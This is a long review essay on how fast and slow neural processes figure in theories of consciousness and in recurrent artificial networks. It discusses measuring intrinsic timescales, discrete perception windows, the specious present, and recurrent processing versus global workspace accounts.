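# Fast and slow processing in theories of consciousness and in artificial networks

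## What a timescale is and how it is measured

Several scientific theories tie conscious experience to processes that run at different speeds. In these theories, fast sensory processing registers what is happening now, while slower processes integrate the results, hold them for a while and distribute them to the rest of the brain. Neuroscientists look for both kinds of process in recordings of brain activity. Engineers have built similar combinations of fast and slow processes into artificial neural networks, where they sometimes improve performance. Whether they have anything to do with making a system conscious is a separate and harder question.

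Speech shows why a brain might need both fast and slow processing. In the sentences that Keitel, Gross and Kayser (2018) played to listeners in *Perceptually relevant speech tracking in auditory and motor cortex*, phonemes (single speech sounds) occurred at 8 to 12.4 per second, words at 1.8 to 3 and phrases at 0.6 to 1.3. A speech sound therefore lasts about a tenth of a second, while a phrase can last more than a second and a half. The listener has to move on from each sound in time to hear the next, yet remember enough of the earlier ones to make out a word. In *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, Gwilliams, King and colleagues (2022) recorded 21 people listening to stories with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain currents. They found that the brain holds the three most recent speech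 sounds at once.

"Conscious" also has more than one meaning. In philosophy, "phenomenal consciousness" is what it is like to be in a state, such as how the voice sounds to the listener. "Access consciousness" is the availability of information for report, reasoning and the control of action, as when the listener can repeat the sentence, draw a conclusion from it or act on it. The two usually occur together, and philosophers dispute whether one can occur without the other. The distinction matters for timing because most experiments collect reports, which are mainly evidence of access. A slow process that occurs whenever people report a word might be part of the experience of hearing it, or only part of becoming able to report it.

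Being conscious at all is different from being conscious of something in particular. A person under deep anaesthesia is not conscious at all, while a listener who misses one word of a sentence is conscious throughout, but not of that word. Comparing anaesthetised with awake brains provides evidence about being conscious at all, and comparing heard with missed words provides evidence about being conscious of something. A timescale that matters for one may not matter for the other.

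### Four senses of "timescale"

Loosely, a timescale is the typical time over which a process changes or keeps a trace of its past. "Fast" and "slow" are relative, so a process that takes 200 milliseconds (ms) is slow compared with one that takes 20 ms but fast compared with one that takes 2,000 ms. Writers use "timescale" for at least four different quantities.

"Timescale" can refer to four different quantities. One is the time constant, written τ (tau), which is the time a decaying trace takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. Another is the update rate, or how often a state can change, which is independent of how long the state lasts. A departure board can refresh every second and show the same train for ten minutes, while a weekly magazine changes less often but may keep nothing from the last issue. Some artificial networks update part of their state only every few steps. A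 third is the delay before a response. A ten-second delay makes a live broadcast reach its audience late but does not blur the sound. The fourth is the duration that an experience represents. A person can recall a two-week holiday in a second or two, and the two weeks are part of what the thought is about, not a measure of how long the thinking takes.

Gwilliams, Marantz and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, used statistical decoders to read 54 linguistic features, from phonetics up to syntax and meaning, from the MEG signals of 21 people who listened to two hours of audiobooks. They trained each decoder on one moment and tested it on the moments before and after. A decoder keeps working as long as the brain holds the information in the same pattern of activity. This lasted 64 ms on average for phonetic features, 224 ms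 for lexical features, and about 730 ms for syntactic features.

So syntax is slow, but it also shows up early. One family of syntactic features became readable 190 ms before the end of a word, and phonetic features only 40 ms before it. These are not reaction times in the ordinary sense, because they are measured from the end of the word, when the listener has already heard nearly all of it and the sentence so far has narrowed down the rest. Even so, anyone who calls syntactic processing "fast" or "slow" has to say in which respect.

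### The leaky integrator

The simplest model of a time constant is the leaky integrator, a unit whose activity x obeys

τ dx/dt = −x + input

The −x term is the leak, which pulls x back towards zero in proportion to its size. Under a constant input, x rises towards the input's value, and the gap between them shrinks to 37% of its size every τ. When the input stops, x decays as e^(−t/τ).

A computer has to advance the equation in steps of some length Δt. Writing (xₙ − xₙ₋₁)/Δt for dx/dt, and taking the right-hand side at the new step, gives

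xₙ = (1 − α) xₙ₋₁ + α · inputₙ, with α = Δt/(τ + Δt)

At each step, the unit keeps a share 1 − α of its old value and adds a share α of the new input. With steps of 10 ms, a unit with τ = 50 ms has α = 0.17 and a unit with τ = 500 ms has α = 0.02. Both units update a hundred times a second and differ only in how much of their old value they keep at each update.

Suppose an input of 1 switches on for 100 ms, about the length of one speech sound, and then switches off. When it ends, x is 1 − e^(−100/τ), which is 0.86 for the unit with τ = 50 ms and 0.18 for the unit with τ = 500 ms. (The stepped version with Δt = 10 ms gives 0.84 for the fast unit, and smaller steps reduce the discrepancy.) Both units then decay, and the fast one falls below the slow one after about 87 ms. At 300 ms after the input ended, the fast unit is at about 0.002 and the slow unit at about 0.10. The fast unit tracked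 the input closely but has lost almost all of its response, while the slow unit responded weakly but retains more than half of its response.

The same trade-off appears with an input that rises and falls regularly. A leaky integrator passes on a fraction 1/√(1 + (2πfτ)²) of the amplitude of an input at frequency f. At ten cycles a second, roughly the rate of speech sounds, the fast unit passes 30% and the slow unit 3%. At one cycle a second, roughly the rate of phrases, they pass 95% and 30%. The slow unit smooths out the individual sounds, which helps in following the phrase but removes the detail needed to tell a "b" from a "p". No single τ is good at both tasks, and this basic engineering argument for having more than one τ doesn't involve consciousness.

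### Recurrence and hidden states

A network of fast units can still respond slowly, because recurrence can lengthen time constants. Recurrence is processing in which later activity feeds back into the units or layers that produced it. If the unit with τ = 50 ms sends 90% of its own activity back to itself, its equation becomes τ dx/dt = −x + 0.9x + input. The leak is now only 0.1x, so after the input stops, the activity decays with a time constant of 50/0.1 = 500 ms, even though the unit's own τ is still 50 ms.

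In *Neural timescales from a computational perspective*, Zeraati, Levina and colleagues (2024) generalize the example above to any linear network whose units share one time constant, τ. Activity in such a network breaks down into patterns that each decay at their own rate. The timescale of a pattern is −τ/Re(λ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the connection matrix (−0.1 in the example). They warn that the time constant set in a model generally differs from the one fitted to recorded activity. Models typically give a neuron's membrane a time constant of 5 to 50 ms, so longer-lasting activity needs another source, such as slow synapses, gradual adaptation or recurrent connections. In a nonlinear network, such as any brain, the timescales change with the network's current state.

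Some theories of consciousness are based on recurrence and others on slow integration, and a slowly decaying signal in a recording could be a sign of either.

Artificial recurrent networks work on the same principle. At every step, the network computes a set of internal numbers from the present input and from their values one step earlier. These numbers are called the hidden state because they are neither the input nor the output. The hidden state holds everything the network retains from earlier in a sentence. The x of the leaky integrator is a hidden state with a single number. A purely feedforward network carries no state from step to step, so it would respond to a word in the same way whatever had come before.

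### Reading a timescale off a recording

Experimenters infer a brain area's τ from how slowly its activity changes. They correlate a recording with a copy of itself shifted by some lag. The correlation is 1 at zero lag and falls as the lag grows, quickly if the influence of past activity fades quickly. The curve of correlation against lag is called the autocorrelation function. For a leaky integrator fed with white noise, this curve is exactly e^(−t/τ), where t is the lag, so experimenters usually fit that curve to the data and report τ. When the recording is of spontaneous activity, with no stimulus, the result is called the intrinsic neural timescale.

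Timescales can also be estimated without fitting an exponential. *IntrinsicTimescales.jl* (Çatal and Northoff, 2025), a software package for such estimates, lists six simple measures: the lags at which the curve reaches one half, 1/e and zero; the area under the curve until it reaches zero; the fitted τ; and the "knee" frequency above which the signal's power spectrum starts to fall. These measures give different values even on perfect data. If the true curve is an exponential with τ = 100 ms, the 1/e lag, the fitted τ and the area are all 100 ms, but the curve reaches one half after 69 ms and never reaches zero. In a real recording, where it reaches zero therefore depends on noise and the recording's length. The choice of measure also tends to vary with the recording method. According to *The brain and its time*, fMRI studies have used the area, while EEG and MEG studies have used the lag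 to one half or 1/e.

Short recordings make timescales harder to measure accurately. An analyst normally subtracts the average of the data before correlating it, and in a short recording this also removes some of the slow drift. *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity* (2020) describes simulations with short trials in which analysing each trial separately skewed the correlations, while an analysis that used all 50 trials together recovered the right value. It recommends running both analyses and trusting the result if they agree. In the simulated brain scans of *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), direct exponential fits underestimated τ, especially with 100 to 300 time points taken 1 to 3 seconds apart, common settings for a real scan.

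One number may also be the wrong thing to look for, because the timescale reported for a brain area is often an average over things that behave quite differently. Shi, Zeraati and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Brain-wide organization of intrinsic timescales at single-neuron resolution*, analysed ten minutes of spontaneous activity from 27,960 neurons across the mouse brain, fitting each neuron with a mixture of up to four exponentials. They got a good fit for only 41% of the neurons; noise or rhythmic activity dominated the rest. Of the neurons that did fit, about half needed two timescales and a further eighth needed three. In V4, an area of the monkey's visual cortex, the recordings in *Intrinsic timescales in the visual cortex change with selective attention* also show at least two timescales in the same spiking activity, which *A doubly stochastic renewal framework for partitioning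 spiking variability* gives as roughly 5 ms and 100 ms.

Çatal and Northoff define the intrinsic timescale as the window in which earlier information can still affect the processing of new input. This definition describes the temporal receptive window instead, and the decay of spontaneous activity is at best indirect evidence about that window. Zeraati and colleagues report that a single neuron's timescale of spontaneous activity does not correlate with its timescale of response to stimuli or tasks, although both lengthen from sensory areas to higher ones.

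### Spikes, electrical fields and blood

Published timescales for the same cortex range from about ten milliseconds to several seconds, and much of that spread comes from the instruments. An electrode close to a neuron records spikes, the pulses neurons use to signal to other cells, and timescales computed from cortical spikes mostly lie between tens and hundreds of milliseconds. Electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography, ECoG) mainly record currents across the membranes of many cells at once, which fluctuate faster. Gao, van den Brink and colleagues (2020), in *Neuronal timescales are functionally dynamic and shaped by cortical microarchitecture*, found ECoG timescales of about 10 to 50 ms across the human cortex. In macaques, they found ECoG timescales about ten times shorter than published spiking timescales from other animals. The order of brain areas from shortest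 to longest timescale was still almost the same for both measures, with a correlation of 0.96, though over a small number of areas.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen rather than electrical activity. These changes lag behind neural activity and blur it. Watanabe, Rees and Masuda (2019) write in *Atypical intrinsic neural timescale in autism* that an electroencephalography (EEG) response at the scalp peaks about 100 ms after a stimulus, while the fMRI response peaks after 5 to 10 seconds.

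Watanabe and colleagues also made the most direct test of how the blood response affects timescales, using EEG and fMRI recorded simultaneously in 17 resting adults. The fMRI timescales were about 100 times longer than the EEG timescales, but the two correlated closely across regions and people. Values from the gamma band of the EEG (30 to 80 cycles per second) accounted for 71% of the variation in the fMRI values. When the team passed the EEG signal through a standard model of the blood response, which spreads each brief event over several seconds, the resulting timescales were about as long as those from fMRI. The blood response therefore accounts for most of the hundredfold difference. The sampling rate also limits how short a timescale fMRI can measure. The scanner took one image every 2.16 seconds, or about 43 time constants for a trace with τ = 50 ms, so such a trace would decay almost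 completely between images.

An fMRI timescale of four seconds is not evidence that the underlying neurons hold information for four seconds. Such timescales can only be used to compare two regions, or the same region in two conditions, and only if the method, the recording length and the measure are the same.

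## Perception from milliseconds to seconds

Besides using recordings, researchers can study the brain's timescales by asking people what they saw, but the answers seem to conflict. People can see motion between two neighbouring stimuli that start only 3 ms apart. Yet two disks that appear 40 ms apart often look simultaneous, and an event several hundred milliseconds after a stimulus can still change what people report having seen. To reconcile these findings, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) proposed in *Time Slices* that the brain analyses a scene quickly and unconsciously, and that the percept (what the person consciously sees) comes later.

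The 3 ms figure is a resolution, the smallest difference in time that affects what someone perceives. Resolution varies between the senses. According to Herzog and colleagues, people can distinguish two clicks 1 to 3 ms apart, two taps on the skin about 10 ms apart and two flashes about 25 ms apart. A fine resolution doesn't imply a short delay between a stimulus and its perception.

### Feature fusion and postdiction

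If a red disk appears briefly and a green disk immediately replaces it, observers see one yellow disk. In this effect, called feature fusion, two stimuli shown in quick succession at the same place look like a single stimulus with mixed features. Fusion also occurs with verniers, pairs of vertical bars, one above the other, with the lower bar shifted slightly to the left or right. When a right-shifted vernier follows a left-shifted one, observers see one vernier whose shift combines the two.

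Fusion alone is not very surprising, since a leaky integrator with a long enough time constant would also mix the two shifts. It is more surprising how long the mixture can still be changed. In a 2009 experiment by Scharnowski, Herzog and others, the two verniers together lasted 60 ms, and the team adjusted the shifts until observers reported each direction half the time. They then applied transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a magnetic pulse that briefly disturbs the cortex under the coil, over the visual areas at the back of the head. Depending on its timing, the pulse biased the reports towards the first vernier or the second, even when it came about 400 ms after the verniers.

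The experiment doesn't quite establish Herzog and colleagues' conclusion that nobody consciously saw the fused vernier before 400 ms, because observers answer from memory. A late pulse might have changed their memory of a percept that had already formed. Dennett and Kinsbourne raised this problem in *Time and the Observer* (1992), and argued that reports could not be used to distinguish a revised memory from a revised percept. The vernier result is some evidence against the memory explanation. A pulse could not favour one vernier over the other in a memory of a single fused shift, so some trace of each vernier must have lasted for 400 ms. But these traces could have lasted unconsciously alongside a percept that formed earlier.

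Postdiction is the more general phenomenon, in which a later stimulus alters the percept of an earlier one. The standard example is colour phi, which Kolers and von Grünau described in 1976. A disk flashes in one place, and then a disk of another colour flashes a short distance away. Observers see a single disk travel between the two places and abruptly change colour about halfway. Before the second disk appears, the brain has no information about where the motion will end or what the new colour will be. The percept of the disk at the midpoint must therefore form after the second flash, although observers see the disk pass the midpoint before that flash. In a similar illusion of touch, rapid taps at the wrist and then near the elbow feel like a series of hops along the arm, including at places that nobody touched.

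### The two-stage model

The oldest explanation of such effects is that vision takes one picture at a time, like a film camera. *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions Are Natural Consequences of Discrete Sampling in the Visual System* (Schneider, 2018) applies this idea to the flash-lag effect, in which a moving object seems to be ahead of a flash that is actually beside it. Schneider could account for the size of this illusion and some related ones by assuming that vision divides its input into moments of 100 to 150 ms and registers a moving object only where it is at the end of each moment.

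A camera model of perception has trouble explaining the 3 ms resolution. A camera that takes a picture every 100 ms, or even every 40 ms, loses the order of events between pictures. A camera fast enough to catch a 3 ms difference would not explain why two disks 40 ms apart merge. A smoothing filter, such as a slow leaky integrator, would blur away differences of a few milliseconds if it smoothed over 400 ms. Its output would also change gradually from one vernier through the mixture to the other, whereas observers see one vernier that doesn't change.

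Herzog and colleagues distinguish the speed of the analysis from the rate at which percepts occur. In the first stage of their model, detectors analyse the stimulus almost continuously and unconsciously, and each attaches a label. A slanted green line that lasts 50 ms gets labels for its colour, slant and duration. Labels for motion and duration are of the same kind as labels for colour. The brain then combines the labels into a consistent interpretation, which can take up to 400 ms. Herzog and colleagues suggest that this process ends when activity reaches an attractor, a stable pattern into which a network settles from many starting points. In the second stage, all the features become conscious together.

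The line's duration is part of the percept's content, so the percept need not last 50 ms. Herzog and colleagues compare this with a digital watch, which counts the rapid oscillations of a quartz crystal but changes its display once a minute. In their model, however, a percept forms whenever the analysis finishes, not on a fixed schedule. If every percept took 400 ms and none overlapped, at most two and a half could form per second.

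The long delay before conscious perception may give the brain time to settle on one interpretation of a scene, so that the viewer doesn't experience the rejected ones. Vision has to recover a three-dimensional scene from flat images on the retina, and infinitely many scenes could produce the same image. During a football match, for example, the images of 22 players keep crossing, and the visual system has to work out which motion belongs to which player. Fast reactions don't have to wait, because unconscious processing can trigger a movement before the percept is complete.

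The model therefore needs at least two speeds to describe human vision, but it doesn't make them a condition of consciousness. The long delay comes from the difficulty of the problem, and the model allows for a conscious system that solves easier problems faster. It also leaves open what makes the final pattern conscious. Herzog and colleagues suggest that the attractor may itself be the conscious state, or that reaching it may trigger a broadcast to the rest of the brain, much like ignition in global workspace theories.

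### Sequential metacontrast

TMS is a crude tool, and the same laboratory later found a way to measure the window with visual stimuli alone. Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, used a display called sequential metacontrast. A vertical line appears in the centre of the screen for 20 ms. Pairs of lines then appear on either side of it at intervals of 40 ms, each pair further out than the last. Observers see two streams of lines moving apart, but they don't see the central line because the later lines mask it. If the central line is a vernier, however, its shift appears in all the lines of the stream that the observer attends to, although those lines are straight.

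The team then added a vernier with the opposite shift further along the stream. When it came 290 ms after the central line, the shifts cancelled, and reports were close to 50% for each direction. The result was the same when observers were told about the opposite shift and asked to report only the central one. At 450 ms, about half of the ten observers could pick out the central shift. At 570 ms, the shifts no longer merged. The window thus lasted between 290 ms and a little over 450 ms, depending on the person. Persistence of the image on the retina or in early vision usually lasts less than 100 ms, so it can't explain this.

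None of this yet requires discrete windows. Perhaps shifts merge whenever they are close enough in time. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues tested this by varying where the shifts fell relative to the start of the display:

| Times of the two opposite shifts | Gap between them | What observers could report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 330 ms | 330 ms | Only the combined shift |
| 0 and 490 ms | 490 ms | The later shift by itself |
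| 50 and 210 ms | 160 ms | Only the combined shift |
| 330 and 490 ms | 160 ms | Either shift by itself |

In the last two rows, the gap is 160 ms and the lines are equally far apart on the screen, yet the shifts merge early in the display and stay separate later. The position of the pair within the display evidently matters as well as the gap. The obvious explanation is that one window opens when the display begins and closes after roughly 450 ms, which would put the shifts at 330 and 490 ms on opposite sides of a boundary. In another experiment, three shifts before the boundary merged with each other, as did three shifts after it, with little merging between the two groups.

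These experiments are small, most with eight to ten observers, but the effects are large. In the experiment that combined shifts at 0, 330 and 490 ms, the team excluded two of its eleven observers because they did not show the expected merging at 330 ms. This was reasonable, since the test makes no sense for someone whose window closes earlier, but the result therefore describes people selected for having a window of about the right length.

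The team built a computer model to show that the two-stage idea could reproduce the data. Leaky integrators collect the shift at each location and store the result when the line disappears. At 425 ms, the model adds up the stored values and passes the sum to a network that selects left or right. A standard decision model, which accumulates evidence until it crosses a threshold, fails here because the first shift alone would push it over the threshold before the opposite one arrived. The team fitted the two-stage model's parameters by hand to one experiment and then reproduced the others with the same parameters. But the team built the 425 ms boundary into the model, so the model doesn't explain why the window closes then.

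In *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2023) investigated what closes the window of unconscious integration. They first replaced the single large shift at the start with three smaller ones spread over about a quarter of a second. This should have lengthened the window if it stays open until enough evidence has arrived, but it made no clear difference. Adding two extra shifts that cancelled each other did lengthen the window, apparently because the brain had more to process. They then shortened the blank gaps between lines from 20.8 ms to 4.2 ms. The window still closed after about the same time, although more lines had been shown.

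The effect of the extra load fits the idea that a percept forms when the analysis is finished, but the evidence result fits it less well. One would expect a network to settle sooner when a strong signal arrives at the outset than when the same signal arrives gradually, and Vogelsang and colleagues say they expected something similar. They suggest that the brain monitors how difficult the task is and sets the window accordingly. The window would then be a kind of timer, and the attractor would no longer explain its length.

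### Could the window slide?

Fekete, Van de Cruys and colleagues (*In the interest of saving time*, 2018) agree that percepts come late and that later events help to shape them, but deny that this makes perception discrete. A window that slides forward continuously also lets later events affect the percept of earlier ones. They cite a 2001 model by Rao, Eagleman and Sejnowski in which the visual system estimates where an object was a moment ago, using input from before and after that moment. The estimates come about 100 ms late, but the system can revise them continuously.

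Their objection to discrete percepts starts from supervenience, the principle that experience can't change unless something in the brain changes. In colour phi, the observer seems to see the disk in one place after another. If one fixed brain state underlay the whole episode, the experience would change while the brain stayed the same. So, they argue, the brain would have to switch states several times during the illusion. Seeing the disk in ten positions in a 350 ms cycle would take about 29 switches a second.

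To find out whether visual cortex could follow rapid switches, Fekete and colleagues analysed voltage-sensitive dye recordings from the primary visual cortex of an awake monkey. They estimated the area's response to a brief stimulus and used it to calculate the response to a signal that jumps abruptly between two levels. The calculated activity had clear steps at 2 jumps a second but changed smoothly at 20. The calculation assumes that the cortex is roughly linear, as Fekete and colleagues acknowledge. Percepts that take 400 ms to form would need only two or three switches a second, which is close to the rate that produced clear steps. The result therefore counts against Herzog's model only if the supervenience argument requires the faster rate.

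Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019) reply to Fekete and colleagues in *Building perception block by block*. They agree that two different percepts need two different brain states, but argue that a percept of motion can be a single state, such as the output of a motion detector, just as a percept of red can. On their view, the experience of motion only seems to be spread out in time. They place themselves close to illusionism, the view that the felt qualities of experience seem to exist but don't exist as distinct entities, and suspect that Fekete and colleagues take those qualities to be real.

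Doerig and colleagues are right about the logic. Supervenience means that experience can't change unless the brain does, but someone could experience a thing as changing while their experience itself stays the same. People who are sure that their experience unfolds as the disk moves will reject that possibility, however, and the experiments can't prove it to them.

Their other argument is empirical. When people watch an apparent-motion display of two disks, they see only one moving disk. If perception relied on a window sliding over the display, they should first see a stationary disk, when the window contains only the first disk, then motion, when it contains both, and finally another stationary disk, when it contains only the second. Menétrey, Vogelsang and Herzog (2021), in *A guideline for linking brain wave findings to the various aspects of discrete perception*, call this mismatch the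 "too-many-percepts-problem".

This is a good argument against a window that simply displays whatever it contains. The model by Rao and colleagues instead waits before estimating each past moment. If the second disk arrives during the wait, the model can treat the first disk as already moving and never produce a stationary one. A wait of only 100 ms would be too short for longer intervals between the disks, so a continuous theory of this kind needs a longer or more flexible delay.

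### What the experiments can decide

Colour phi is not evidence for one view over the other, because both can explain why the percept comes late and, as Fekete and colleagues point out, neither explains why the disk's position changes smoothly while its colour jumps. The evidence from brain waves is also inconclusive so far. People's ability to detect faint stimuli varies with the phase of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of 8 to 13 cycles a second, and some researchers take each cycle to be one frame of perception. Although Menétrey and colleagues think perception is discrete, they object that the rhythm might only modulate unconscious processing. They also ask how a smooth wave could produce abrupt steps, and why this rhythm should matter more than the others, given that published estimates of a frame's length range from about 4.5 ms to 200 ms.

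A better test would keep the interval between two events fixed and change only their position relative to the supposed frames. *Is Consciousness a "Stream"?* describes the prediction that two flashes should look simultaneous if they fall within one frame and successive if a boundary separates them. A smoothly sliding window of fixed width has no such boundaries, so the pair should look the same every time. The metacontrast experiments come close to this test and have the advantage that the start of the display fixes the window's position. Two shifts 160 ms apart merged in one position but not in the other, which is hard to reconcile with a sliding window of constant width.

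This still doesn't show that experience itself is discrete. The observers reported the direction of a shift, so the results show only how the brain combines that one feature. Lines also moved across the screen throughout each trial, and nobody established whether the observers saw this motion as it happened or only after the window closed. A continuous theory could still be true even if the brain collects some features in separate batches for each object. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues also note that they don't know how or when windows start in natural scenes, where a single stimulus rarely follows a blank screen.

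Another of Fekete and colleagues' objections also concerns natural scenes. Someone at a street corner sees and hears several things that start and stop at different times. If each has its own window, the windows will overlap and something in the person's experience will be changing almost constantly. If they all share one window, it is unclear which event opens it.

White (2018), in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, reviewed the wider evidence and found no consistent support for any proposed frame length. In his view, perceptual timing is too flexible for regular frames, and theorists have not worked out what marks the boundary of a frame or where the brain holds information until the next one. The two-stage model avoids the first objection because its percepts do not occur at regular intervals, and the stored values in the metacontrast model are at least a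 proposal for where the information is held. The two-stage model does not settle what marks the boundaries. White also doubts that anyone has made clear what evidence would demonstrate frames, though the fixed-interval test seems a reasonable start.

### The specious present

Even if each percept forms at a single moment, people seem to experience stretches of time much longer than half a second. A listener hears the notes of a phrase as a tune, with the last note coming after the others. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist and philosopher William James called this short stretch the "specious present", a term he took from an earlier writer. James argued that the present people experience has some duration and includes what has just happened, unlike the strict present, which is a single point in time.

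Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the philosophical study of first-person experience), analysed the structure of our experience of time. When someone hears a note in a melody, they are aware of the note sounding now, which he called the impression. They are also still aware of the previous notes as just past, which he called retention, and have some anticipation of what comes next, which he called protention. Retention is part of hearing the melody, whereas ordinary recollection brings the melody back to mind after it has ended.

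Philosophers now usually distinguish three accounts, according to whether experiences, and the things they represent, take up time.

- In the cinematic account, neither does. Experience is a series of momentary snapshots with static content. Its main difficulty, which James saw clearly, is that a succession of experiences is not yet an experience of succession.
- In the extensional account, both do. Hearing a one-second phrase takes a second, and the parts of the experience follow one another as the notes do. Its defenders have to explain what joins these parts into one experience.
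- In the retentional account, an experience is momentary but its content covers a stretch of time, as a single painting might depict a whole journey. Its defenders have to explain why a listener who is aware of several notes at once doesn't hear a chord.

Much of the dispute over discrete perception repeats the older one between retentional and extensional accounts. Doerig and colleagues' motion label is a momentary state that represents something extended in time, which is close to the retentional account, even though their percepts come one at a time like frames. Fekete and colleagues hold that a percept is the whole process, much as a reader's understanding of a sentence develops during the reading, which is closer to the extensional account.

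Singhal and Srinivasan (2021), in *Time and time again*, suggest that the three accounts needn't compete, because each may describe a different level of a nested hierarchy. They place cinematic snapshots at the fastest level, extensional experience above it, and retentional experience at the slowest level, which holds the contents of the others together over a longer period. According to *Consciousness Without Content*, the levels in hierarchical theories of time perception generally range from 30 to 100 ms at the bottom to a few seconds at the top. An advantage of the proposal is that no single account has to cover both a 40 ms flash and a musical phrase. But if the two-stage model is right, a percept that forms within half a second already represents motion and duration in the retentional manner, so retentional representation can't belong to the slowest level alone.

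### Is the present three seconds long?

In *Time consciousness*, Kent and Wittmann (2021) think that theories of consciousness have largely ignored the slower levels. They distinguish functional moments, which last up to a few hundred milliseconds and are not conscious by themselves, from the experienced moment, which lasts up to about three seconds. Events within one functional moment have no order. The experienced moment contains many functional moments and keeps their order. They give the example of a listener who hears the opening of "Hey Jude" both as two separate words and as one phrase.

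Kent and Wittmann draw on a review of eight theories. Four deal mainly with the first 100 to 300 ms after a stimulus, including integrated information theory and global neuronal workspace theory, two of the most prominent. Only one of the eight, the temporo-spatial theory, explicitly covers seconds to minutes. Kent and Wittmann attribute the workspace theory's neglect of longer durations largely to method. Researchers typically flash a hard-to-see stimulus and compare brain activity on trials when people notice it with trials when they don't. Such an experiment can show when a stimulus becomes reportable but reveals little about the seconds that follow. Kent and Wittmann recommend tasks with no stimulus at all, such as waiting through an empty interval. They also want any plausible demonstration of artificial consciousness to include an account of the longer present.

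That demand is strong if the longer present is a fixed feature of experience, but much weaker if "three seconds" is a rough average over unrelated processes. Evidence for the longer present comes from several kinds of task. People can easily and accurately tap along to a regular beat if the beats are no more than about three seconds apart. They also tend to group beats into units of a few seconds, and studies of ambiguous figures and distorted film clips have suggested divisions of similar length.

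White, who also doubts discrete frames, reviewed such findings in 2017 and rejected the idea of a single three-second present. The different tasks may instead depend on several mechanisms of varying duration. Kent and Wittmann acknowledge the dispute but reply that the tasks still point to a similar range of times. This reply is weak because several processes can each last a few seconds without sharing a mechanism. A limit on tapping could come from working memory or from the ability to predict the next beat, and a switch between two views of an ambiguous figure could come from slow adaptation in visual cortex. None of these is obviously a measure of how much time a person experiences at once.

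The figure is also imprecise. Kent and Wittmann elsewhere give the experienced moment a range from a few hundred milliseconds to a few seconds, roughly a factor of ten. James thought the specious present might last from a few seconds to about a minute. Husserl supposed its length was constant but gave no measurement.

Arstila raised a philosophical objection in *Temporal experiences without the specious present* (2018), arguing that people can experience change and motion without any extended present. The motion label in the two-stage model shows how that might work over short times, but it is less clear that a label could do the same for a musical phrase, in which the listener is aware of particular notes in a particular order. Working memory could supply the earlier notes, however. To show that the phrase fits within one experienced present, researchers would have to distinguish hearing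 the earlier notes as just past from remembering them very soon afterwards, and a report given at the end of the phrase is compatible with both.

The case for a fixed three-second unit is therefore much weaker than the case for integration windows of a few hundred milliseconds. In the metacontrast experiments, the same gap between two events had different effects on either side of a boundary. Tapping to a beat can't provide comparable evidence for a three-second unit. Listeners would have to hear two notes, a fixed time apart, as one phrase in one position and as separate in another, with the tune's rhythm and grouping held constant.

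## From first response to conscious access

The best-supported integration windows last a few hundred milliseconds, and the brain does a lot of processing in that time. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) presents a debate between proponents of five theories. One of them, Victor Lamme, divides the brain's response to an image into four stages.

Suppose a face appears on a screen for 50 ms. For about the first 100 ms, signals pass forward from one visual area to the next in what is called the feedforward sweep, and neurons extract features such as colour, orientation and motion. At about 200 ms, the sweep may reach frontal motor areas and start to prepare an action. Around the same time, higher visual areas begin sending signals back to lower ones, which is called local recurrence. A neuron that detects a short edge can then respond differently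 depending on whether the edge belongs to the face or to the background. Finally, well after the face has disappeared from the screen, recurrent activity spreads through much of the brain, including frontal cortex, and the person can remember the face and say that they saw it.

The feedforward sweep seems to be unconscious however far it goes. Neurons in anaesthetised animals still respond to simple and complex features, and a face can activate the area of visual cortex that specialises in faces even in people who don't report seeing it. The theories disagree about the stages after the sweep.

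### Local recurrence or global broadcast

According to Lamme's recurrent processing theory, local recurrence within visual cortex may be enough for phenomenal consciousness. The later spread to frontal areas adds access, so that the person can report an experience they were already having. Lamme points out that recurrent activity disappears under anaesthesia, and that it differs between visible and masked images and between trials on which a monkey does and doesn't see the same stimulus.

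According to global neuronal workspace theory, consciousness begins later, with the global spread. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe the workspace as a network of neurons with long-range axons, densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. It amplifies one representation, sustains it and shares it across the cortex. Being conscious of the face, in the sense of access consciousness, means that information about it has entered this network. This entry is abrupt and is called ignition. *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente* (Dehaene, 2026) describes ignition as a phase transition, a sudden change of state like water freezing, after which the active workspace neurons broadcast signals back to all the specialised processors.

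The workspace has to hold its content for longer than the processors hold theirs, because finding the name that goes with a face and saying it aloud take longer than detecting the face's edges. If the workspace's content changed as quickly as activity in early visual cortex, the information about the face would be lost before the speech system could use it. The visual processors couldn't hold the face until the speech system had finished, either, without leaving the person blind to whatever appeared next. So the processors keep running in parallel, mostly unconsciously, while the workspace holds one content for all of them and other contents wait in temporary buffers. The workspace is slow in that it holds each content for longer and can accept new ones less often, although the switch itself is fast.

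This makes separate timescales close to a requirement of workspace theory, though only their relative lengths matter. Dehaene estimates that workspace activity in the brain lasts at least 100 to 200 ms. He also thinks that consciousness is a type of information processing that machines could in principle carry out, so the figure presumably applies to brains and not to consciousness in general. In recurrent processing theory, separate timescales look more like a by-product. The theory requires a feedback loop, and feedback comes after the signal that triggers it, but no particular difference between time constants is required.

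Part of the disagreement is about words. When the processing of a face has reached only local recurrence, workspace theorists would call the face "preconscious", whereas Lamme would say the person sees it but cannot yet report it. He concedes that the debate becomes "almost a matter of taste" when each side has its own criterion for consciousness.

### How slow feedback produces a threshold

People usually fail to see a flashed image if another image, the mask, follows it too soon. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) puts the interval needed to see the first image at about 50 ms. Models of conscious access explain this interval as the time a recurrent loop needs for its activity to become self-sustaining.

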